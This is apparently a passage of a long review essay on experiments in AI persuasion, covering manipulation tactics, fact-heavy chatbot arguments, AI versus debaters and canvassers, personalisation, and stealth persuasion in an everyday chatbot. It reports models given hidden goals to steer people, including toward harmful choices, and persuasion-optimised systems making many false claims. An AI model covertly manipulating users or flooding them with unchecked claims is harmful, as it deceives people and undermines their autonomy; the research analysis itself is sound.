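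One likely reason the rate did not predict success is that it combined tactics linked to opposite outcomes. People were less likely to move in the direction the model was pushing in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where the model maligned a group or sowed doubt about their environment. These correlations may not show the effects of the tactics, since a model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. They are also tentative because the team did not adjust them for the number of comparisons and had to revise them after finding a data-filtering error.

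Even when instructed to manipulate, the model used none of the eight tactics in about 70% of its responses, and ordinary arguments may have produced most of the effect. The tactics are also difficult to count. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set.

More importantly, the team counted tactics only in the policy studies. In health, where the instruction to manipulate clearly changed the results, nobody knows how often the model followed it. The evidence that how often a model uses tactics doesn't predict its success is therefore good for policy but thin elsewhere.

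### Conversation against a 200-word message

The DeepMind study isn't a clean comparison of text with conversation, because the cards and the model did not make the same case in the same words. A cleaner comparison would have the same model write the text and hold the conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) includes such a test, as part of a much larger study with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

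Some participants read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others discussed the issue with the model for two to ten turns. The written argument moved people 6.1 points relative to the control group, and the discussion moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the text moved people 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Both models moved people about 50% more through conversation than through text.

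A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. That is much more durable than the early campaign effects in Kalla and Broockman's research, but they measured votes for familiar parties, while Hackenburg's team measured agreement with single policy statements, on which people may hold weaker views.

The average conversation took nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about one. The advantage of conversation could come from answering the person's own objections or just from the extra time and arguments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that American participants were not clearly more persuaded by interactive messages than by a generic one. I give more weight to the *Science* result because a study that large can detect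 a 3-point difference that a smaller one could easily miss. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that smaller studies had pointed the other way.

### More facts and more false ones

Hackenburg's team also varied how the models argued by giving each one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to focus on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and deep canvassing, a technique in which canvassers listen at length and swap personal experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

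The researchers checked 466,769 claims with a language model that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy fell when models included more information. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to give facts, compared with 78% otherwise. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

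The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the team told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the number of claims. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Models that have to keep producing facts probably make false claims because they run out of good ones.

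People can also train a model to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies each time, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points. A group with little money could therefore build its own persuasive system and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

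The reward model comes close to what Klenk calls indifference, since it ranks replies only by their predicted persuasive effect on the person. The replies may still look like rational persuasion because they consist mostly of facts.

For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the team estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. If such a conversation lasts nine minutes, the person hears more than two claims a minute. They can in principle examine and reject each one, but hardly anyone could do so that quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that supplying so much information could let AI outdo even elite human persuaders. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested this prediction by comparing AI with debaters and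 canvassers.

### Elections, and the comparison with advertisements

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because a choice between two candidates is harder to change than an opinion on a single policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, randomly assigning people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. According to Science News, models arguing for Trump moved Harris voters toward him, and vice versa.

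This comparison covers only people who received the message. In the formula from the last section, conversation raises the change per attentive person but doesn't affect how many people pay attention. The participants had also agreed to a discussion, whereas an advertisement interrupts someone for about half a minute while they watch something else. And a shift in how warmly people feel about a candidate doesn't measure how many of them change their vote. I think the study is good evidence that a conversation persuades people more than an advertisement once they are listening, but weak evidence about what a campaign could do with chatbots.

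As in the *Science* study, facts mattered. Nature Asia (2025) reports that policy arguments persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities, and that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say that such uneven inaccuracy can spread "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". In the DeepMind experiment, the model with only a hidden goal also had instructions not to invent misinformation. Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics rather than accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model complied.

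### Does it help to know the person?

Many people fear that an AI system will learn about someone and pick the argument most likely to persuade them. The evidence on whether this personalisation works is mixed, though less mixed than it first appears.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a model's replies. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations tagged with those opinions and nine personal details, such as age, gender and party. In the third method, the reward model used all of this information to choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain from personalisation is probably real but small. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages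 customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They used ChatGPT to write messages that matched a reader's personality or politics, and readers rated the matching messages as more persuasive. In one of their studies, people who were one standard deviation more liberal were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal rather than conservative messages. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that people prefer arguments that suit them, but it doesn't show that those arguments change their minds.

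Results on actual donations are more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals written by language models raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an agent that misjudges someone may do better with a generic appeal.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the studies may disagree partly because researchers personalise in different ways. The effect may also depend on whether the message is fixed. A profile would add little to a chatbot that already reads and answers everything the person types, but more to a fixed message, which can't respond. Argyle's result counts against this explanation, since customising didn't clearly help there. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in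 its review that had explicitly tested personalisation, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

An AI agent could also use information that people don't know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people debate GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In the first half of each session, participants did not know that the model sometimes received these signals. When it did, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than when it did not. Over the whole session, participants' opinions moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

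With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller. The model was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone in the conversations where it had the signals, but not in the others, so the instructions may account for some of the difference. It asked fewer questions in the conversations with signals, and may simply have sounded more confident. I would treat this result as a reason to run a bigger study.

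The evidence so far suggests that knowing someone's age, party and initial opinion makes a well-informed argument only slightly more persuasive in a single conversation. None of these experiments tested the different kind of knowledge an assistant would have after a year of conversations about someone's debts and divorce.

### An assistant that gives bad advice on purpose

A smaller experiment, unlike DeepMind's, included an assistant that was only trying to help. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed these decisions with this neutral assistant, one with a hidden goal of steering them to a harmful option, or one with both that goal and a set of psychological strategies.

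In the emotional scenarios, people shifted towards a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in around 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives the neutral assistant's figure as 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, so the exact gap between the manipulative and neutral assistants is uncertain, but it is large either way.

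As in DeepMind's policy studies, adding strategies to the hidden goal didn't lead more people to choose badly, but with roughly 40 people in each group, this study would have missed a modest difference. Participants' comments suggest that the strategies may lose some of their effect by making the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of those who talked to the assistant with the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. DeepMind's policy participants also rated the model as slightly less balanced when it was instructed to use tactics.

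### What paid, attentive participants can show

All of these experiments assigned people at random, so they can show that a conversation caused a change in the people who had it. But the conditions were unusually favourable to the persuader. Participants in DeepMind's policy studies could not leave their browser window. This rule was meant to keep them from discovering that the charities didn't exist, but it also kept them from looking up the model's claims. Nobody argued the other side. The funds and supplements were new to everyone, so people had no experience or loyalty to weigh against the model's advice.

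In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. Ethics rules prevent researchers from doing real harm, so the most anyone could lose was a few dollars. Sabour's team excluded people whose health conditions might make them vulnerable to distress, though they are among the people one would most worry about. In the election experiments, participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and someone who doesn't know may be less guarded.

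The largest gap in the evidence is that we don't know whether people would hold these conversations unpaid. Hackenburg's participants needed only two turns to earn their fee and took seven on average, which suggests that they found the discussion interesting. But they had signed up on Prolific, a website where people do surveys for money. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to take part a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to get people into.

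The reply rate from the midterm campaign gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1.7% of them, or 17,000 people, have a full conversation that moves each of them 9 points. A 200-word message that moves each reader 6.1 points would produce the same total shift if about 25,000 people, or 2.5% of those contacted, read it to the end. This comparison overstates the chatbot's effect, because replying to a text message takes much less effort than discussing tax policy for nine minutes.

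## AI against debaters and canvassers: the UK AI Security Institute experiment

The experiments described so far compared conversation with cards, short texts and advertisements, but a campaign can also hire people to hold conversations. Earlier studies had mostly found models and people about equally persuasive, but it was unclear whether a model could out-persuade skilled people who had prepared and had a financial incentive to win. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, supported an experiment to find out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

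### The people the models faced

The researchers recruited several groups of human persuaders. The largest was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, not selected for skill. Another 87 had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 were elite debaters who had competed at world championships. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

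The experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater also held about five practice conversations, totalling an hour and a half. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, while the people they were trying to persuade earned about £12. The canvassers also received the issues a week in advance and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

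Each participant answered three questions about a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a model, and then answered the questions again. Nobody told them which they were chatting with. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade with information, the approach that worked best in the *Science* study. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

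The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not use text from a chatbot. This also ruled out prepared answers, which a real campaigner might use. The persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied.

### How far ahead the models were

The models moved opinions further than every group did: 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.6 further than the tournament winners, 4.6 further than the elite debaters and 5.9 further than the professional canvassers. The elite debaters therefore moved opinions about 3.6 points further than ordinary people, which is less than the models' lead over the debaters.

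Individual talent made little difference. Within a group, the standard deviation of persuaders' effects was only about 0.7 points, and no individual did better than the models. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. However, all the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better.

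The contest was closer in Oxford-style debates, where two sides argue over a motion. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a model faced human experts and won 51.2% of the time, ranking sixth of 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans on clarity and confidence but about the same on evidence and originality. However, they were judging how well each side argued, not having a conversation about their own opinions.

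In September 2026 the Institute's team surveyed its participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models were still 1.5 points ahead.

### Slowing the models down

The models wrote much more than people did, and much faster. The team tested whether this explained the models' lead by limiting some models to roughly a debater's length and speed. They also gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

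| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

The 6.0-point figure for uncoached debaters comes from their study alone, while the 4.6-point lead given above is pooled across the opinion studies.

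The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the team reset the target every day to correct for the average so far. For example, if the goal was 51 words and a model had averaged 60 in the first half of its conversations, the target for the second half would be 42.

When AI was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It still appeared to be ahead of the uncoached debaters, who had trailed it by 6.0 points in the earlier study, so something other than length and speed may explain a small part of its lead.

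The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the other side understood them fell by 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the team accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was about 1 point and could easily have been zero.

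This is good evidence that the models' lead comes from how much they write and how quickly. The evidence that the number of claims is what matters is somewhat weaker, because the restriction changed length and speed together and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and it also predicted which human persuaders did well.

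### Donations to Save the Children

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the team also tested whether the models could get people to donate money. They worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and recruited 18 of its canvassers. Participants talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to a model about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The team told Claude to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

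Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to Claude and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's advantage came partly from persuading more people to give (by 6 percentage points) and partly from larger gifts among those who gave (by 13p on average). When the team offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

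Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the study overstates this result, because donations of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. AppcoUK's own records support the objection, since the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Its canvassers are presumably good at soliciting donations of that size, and the experiment didn't test that skill. They also had to type, so they couldn't use their faces or voices to persuade people. Linch, like Tadepalli, doubts that the models' lead would hold outside the lab.

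The donation study also raises a difficulty for the information explanation. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team had models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Participants who said they had learned more changed their opinions more but were no more likely to sign.

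One possible reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters don't need more facts, though they may need encouragement to act, so the number of claims may explain why AI wins arguments but not why it raised more money. Participants in the donation study rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven of the persuasive techniques they were asked about, with the largest differences for planning how to act and building up from small commitments. However, people who had been convinced may have rated everything higher.

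### Conspiracy theories with the facts removed

The Institute's experiment changed how much the models said. Researchers can also test what makes a conversation persuasive with an ablation, removing one ingredient at a time to see what happens. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated their confidence again. The first experiment had 1,290 American participants, whose average starting rating was about 82.

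| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |

Removing the facts cut the effect by about two-thirds. The model still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. None of the other changes made a detectable difference, including announcing the intent to persuade, which lowered the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from 6.1 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it can't rule out a moderate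 loss.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a different result when 1,500 British adults discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Telling people it was an AI made no difference, and nearly everyone had already realised it was. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it should conceal its goal. Seeing the instructions halved the shift in opinion, from 12.6 points to 6.3. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

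The two results conflict less than they seem to. The British participants learned that the chatbot was supposed to hide something from them, which is worse than learning that it is meant to change their minds. The effect of the announcement in the conspiracy experiment is also uncertain, and a halving is unlikely but just within the interval.

The conspiracy experiment also seems to conflict with the Institute's explanation, because shorter replies worked at least as well as long ones, but it was far too small to detect the difference that explanation predicts. The shorter conversations contained about 18 claims, compared with 26 in the standard version. In the Institute's data, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving lowered it by about the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12, about 1.6 halvings, lowered persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 2.6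 points per halving. At that rate, going from 26 to 18, a little over half a halving, would lower it by about 1.5 points. This estimate is rough because the two teams counted claims differently.

Relevance may also matter more than quantity when a model responds to a person's own reasons. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's theory kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. A model can also help when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. It used less rational persuasion than it did with older theories, and more often advised caution while little was known.

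### Is it rational persuasion?

If the models' advantage does come from the number of claims they make, whether they are manipulative depends on how those claims affect the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest some possibilities that their data can't distinguish. Each claim may strengthen the case a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

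A person who weighs the claims, or finds one that answers her own worry, is reasoning, while a person who is impressed by how many there are is using a mental shortcut. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) attributes the process harm of manipulation to its use of such shortcuts.

There is a good case that people are reasoning when chatbots persuade them. The conversations about conspiracy theories lost most of their effect without evidence, and participants who changed their minds mostly credited the facts and logic. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots in political experiments were also far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. David Rand, who worked on those experiments, takes this as evidence against the view that people ignore facts that conflict with their political identity.

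The models' effects also lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so this is some evidence that the models did not merely overwhelm their listeners. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the effect disappeared for both the models and the humans.

The opposing argument is that people can't examine so many claims. In the Institute's experiment, participants were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If participants had been checking the claims, the false ones should have had less effect.

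Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compares the models' approach to the "Gish gallop", according to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*. In this debating tactic, named after the creationist Duane Gish, a speaker produces facts and figures faster than anyone can sort them out.

The right answer probably depends on the conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, the model responded to reasons the participants had given. Most of the effect remained when the model sent only a single message, which people could read at their own pace. Telling participants about the goal in advance didn't clearly weaken the effect. That looks like rational persuasion, even if it happened quickly.

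The policy conversations are harder to defend. A well-informed person could support or oppose most of the proposals, so a long list of true facts from one side can still mislead someone about the balance of evidence. The bank's assistant misleads in the same way when it leaves out the fee. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, half of the effect disappeared when people saw the instructions, which suggests that it partly depended on their not knowing the goal. That makes it at least partly manipulation on the hidden-influence account, and also on Klenk's account if the designers chose facts only because facts persuade people.

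An experiment could test this by giving people the same claims, plus time and a search engine to check them. If their opinions moved just as far, that would favour the rational account. If their opinions moved less once they found errors and omissions, the original effect depended on people being unable to check the claims.

### Spoken conversations

If the models win by writing more, they should lose some of their advantage in speech. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace, and a model can't talk much faster than a person can listen. Voice experiments so far show that models can change opinions by speaking, but they don't show whether the models are still more persuasive than people.

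*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people in the UK and their opinions about feminism. Most of them talked aloud to GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Some versions of the model were told to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, but none were told to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model that argued "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards its view, and the one that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards its own. A model with no assigned view moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

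The results fit the idea that information persuades. The model brought in outside evidence in 98% of conversations when arguing "not far enough", compared with 88% when arguing "too far". It flattered or accommodated people in nearly all conversations, but this was not associated with changes in opinion. The model may have had better arguments for one side, or a leaning of its own. The experiment also covered only one topic.

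These conversations averaged about 1,300 words, counting both speakers. In a typical six-turn conversation, the Institute's unrestricted models alone would have written about 1,760 words. Spoken models can therefore persuade people with far fewer words, though the experiments differ too much to compare their effects directly.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people who talked to a speaking model also changed their views more than people in control conversations. They could read a transcript as they talked, so the experiment only partly tested the effect of speech.

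The experiment on feminism included neither a human persuader nor a text version, so it can't show whether a debater would be as persuasive as a model if both spoke. Hackenburg and colleagues think people might do better in a courtroom or a negotiation, where rapport and standing matter more. But they also cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, so a face and a voice may not help as much as one would expect.

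## Eight weeks of hidden argument in an everyday chatbot

In nearly all the experiments so far, people sat down to discuss the same issue the model was supposed to change their minds about. Outside a study, people open a chatbot to fix an email or plan a meal, and they can close it if it starts lecturing them about tariffs. Anyone who wanted to change people's politics through an everyday assistant would probably have to do it quietly, in conversations that users had started for other reasons. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that tested this approach. Joshua Kalla is the Yale political scientist whose earlier work with Broockman found that campaign contact barely changes votes in general elections.

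### What the experiment compared

The researchers recorded their design and planned analysis in advance (preregistration), then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a custom-built chatbot with a hidden goal of arguing against each user's initial view of a particular economic policy whenever that policy came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group did too, then had one conversation that openly aimed to change their minds.

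Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla equates these shifts with changes of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

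The chatbot with the hidden goal was more limited than what a real operator might build. It argued about only one policy, and only when that policy came up. It argued against the policy to supporters and for it to opponents, which makes sense in an experiment because everyone's opinion has room to shift. But a company or government with an agenda would push all its users the same way, and many of them would already agree.

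The hidden arguments were attempted manipulation on the hidden-influence account, so there was process harm even though they changed few beliefs.

### Whether the small effect differs from zero

A study of this size can hardly distinguish a shift of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(2/1,050), or about 0.044 standard deviations. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the estimate, so the interval is −0.05 to 0.12 for the effect of the hidden arguments and 0.27 to 0.45 for the effect of the open conversation.

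These intervals are estimates from the sample size, not Kalla's own. The real intervals could be narrower, because researchers usually adjust for what people thought beforehand, or wider, if many people dropped out over the eight weeks. With that adjustment, the interval for the hidden arguments would exclude zero only if people's answers at the start correlated with their later answers at more than 0.9, and answers to few survey questions about policy are that stable.

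On the yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 4 points either way if opinion was evenly split. A measured effect of 1 point could therefore reflect no true effect or one of 4 or 5 points, which would matter in a close election. Reliably detecting a true effect of 1 point would take about 39,000 people in each group.

The gap between hidden and open persuasion is much more certain. The upper end of the estimated interval for the hidden arguments, 0.12, is less than half the lower end of the interval for the open conversation.

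### How often the subject came up

The average shift of 0.034 standard deviations covers everyone who had the altered chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the subject came up with only one user in ten, the shift among those users would have to be 0.34 to produce that average, which would make the hidden arguments about as effective as the open conversation. If it came up with four users in ten, the shift among them would be 0.085, about a quarter of the open effect. If it came up with everyone, the hidden arguments were about a tenth as effective.

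If the arguments worked well but few people heard them, an operator could get a much larger effect by having the chatbot raise the subject itself. If everyone heard them and hardly anyone changed their mind, raising the subject more often would achieve little. In that case, people may pay less attention to a political aside while they are trying to get something else done.

Other evidence on how often people discuss politics with chatbots is indirect. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit by Princeton researchers, who recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Each user asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from past conversations. It mentioned politics, elections or government for 41% of users before the 2026 midterms and 50% about a week after. These figures are probably far higher than the share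 who would discuss one economic policy in eight weeks, since they cover any political subject and a user's whole history. They also rely on ChatGPT's own account of that history.

In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. People can also bring up economic policy without meaning to, for instance by asking why their rent has gone up. One user in ten is plausible for Kalla's experiment, but that is a guess.

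The average effect may also have been small because some users noticed that the chatbot kept returning to one side and discounted what it wrote. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the shift in opinion halved.

A study in *Science Advances* points the other way. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with the help of a biased AI system. Their views moved towards the system's position, and further than when they read similar suggestions as static text. Warning them about the bias, before or after, didn't reduce the effect. A general warning may be less useful than seeing the instructions, because people still don't know which suggestions to distrust.

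The writing experiment also suggests that an assistant can quietly influence people on a subject when their task is about that subject. Everyone who writes an essay on the death penalty with an assistant has to think about the issue, while most people who ask for a recipe never discuss economic policy.

### Campaigns that text voters with AI

A political campaign, by contrast, can argue openly but has to get strangers to respond. In 2024 the company Civox offered Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, an AI voice system to telephone voters. The system made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Diemer told reporters that nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that called itself an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*.

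In the 2026 midterms, campaigns tried text messages instead. In almost all cases, a person writes and sends the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Campaigns supply the material, which at Convos, one of the vendors, means the candidate's website, speeches and press releases. Convos' founder told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that the agent discusses nothing else. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

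Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its agents in deep canvassing. This may not be the best choice, since deep canvassing did worse in the *Science* experiment than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The reported reply rates are low:

- Vector had sent 2.5 million messages by July and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. It later reported over 3 million messages and over 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%.
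- Defend Our Courts, a group that supported Chris Taylor in the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, texted more than 1.1 million people and got more than 10,000 responses, or about 0.9%, as it told Wisconsin Public Radio.
- The campaign that Tadepalli cites got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gave KERA News a much higher figure of 5 to 10%. The two figures may be compatible, because a campaign often texts the same person several times. If each voter received five messages on average, one conversation per hundred messages would mean that 5% of voters had replied. But Santalucia is selling the service, and the Wisconsin figure, which counts people rather than messages, is under 1%.

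Santalucia said that 10 to 20% of people who reply go on to exchange ten or more texts. At a reply rate of 1.7%, only 1,700 to 3,400 out of a million people texted would have anything like the discussions in the experiments.

### Do laboratory results overstate persuasion?

Tadepalli and Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, accept that models beat expert humans in persuasion experiments, but doubt that this makes the models powerful persuaders in the real world. Tadepalli adds that people willing to take part in such experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

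Linch rates current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, well below what the UK AI Security Institute's contest would suggest. His definition of persuasion covers much more than argument, including building relationships, holding a crowd's attention and inventing ideologies. A model could therefore beat champion debaters in text conversations and still deserve his rating, so his view conflicts less with the Institute's results than it appears to. He also says he gives more weight to his overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, though he grants that experiments may underestimate what the models can do, partly because ethics rules limit what researchers can try.

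*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes the related criticism that most of the research measures attitude change under enforced exposure. This is right, but it concerns only one term in the reach formula, the share of people who pay attention, which is nearly 100% when exposure is enforced. The 1.7% reply rate is good evidence that the real share is tiny, but it is no evidence that the people who do reply are harder to persuade than the people in experiments.

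Tadepalli's argument from the election polls is weaker. He reasons that because Republicans did most of the AI messaging, its success should have produced a late swing towards them that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats. This comparison is too coarse to detect an ordinary advertising effect, and it has other problems.

Polls include people the messages have already persuaded. If an AI advertisement changed a voter's mind in September, an October poll would record the new opinion, so the polls would match the election result. Persuasion would show up as a difference between the two only if it happened after the last polls or among people pollsters can't reach.

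The advertisements were also static content, so their failure would be weak evidence about conversation. Vector and Defend Our Courts, the two text operations with published counts, worked for Democrats or for a candidate whom Democrats favoured. Democrats did better than their polls, but it would be unreasonable to credit the chatbots. Even if each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had been as effective as Kalla's open one, they would have changed about 7,350 people across all the races the firm worked on. No national or state poll could detect a change that small, whichever side it helped.

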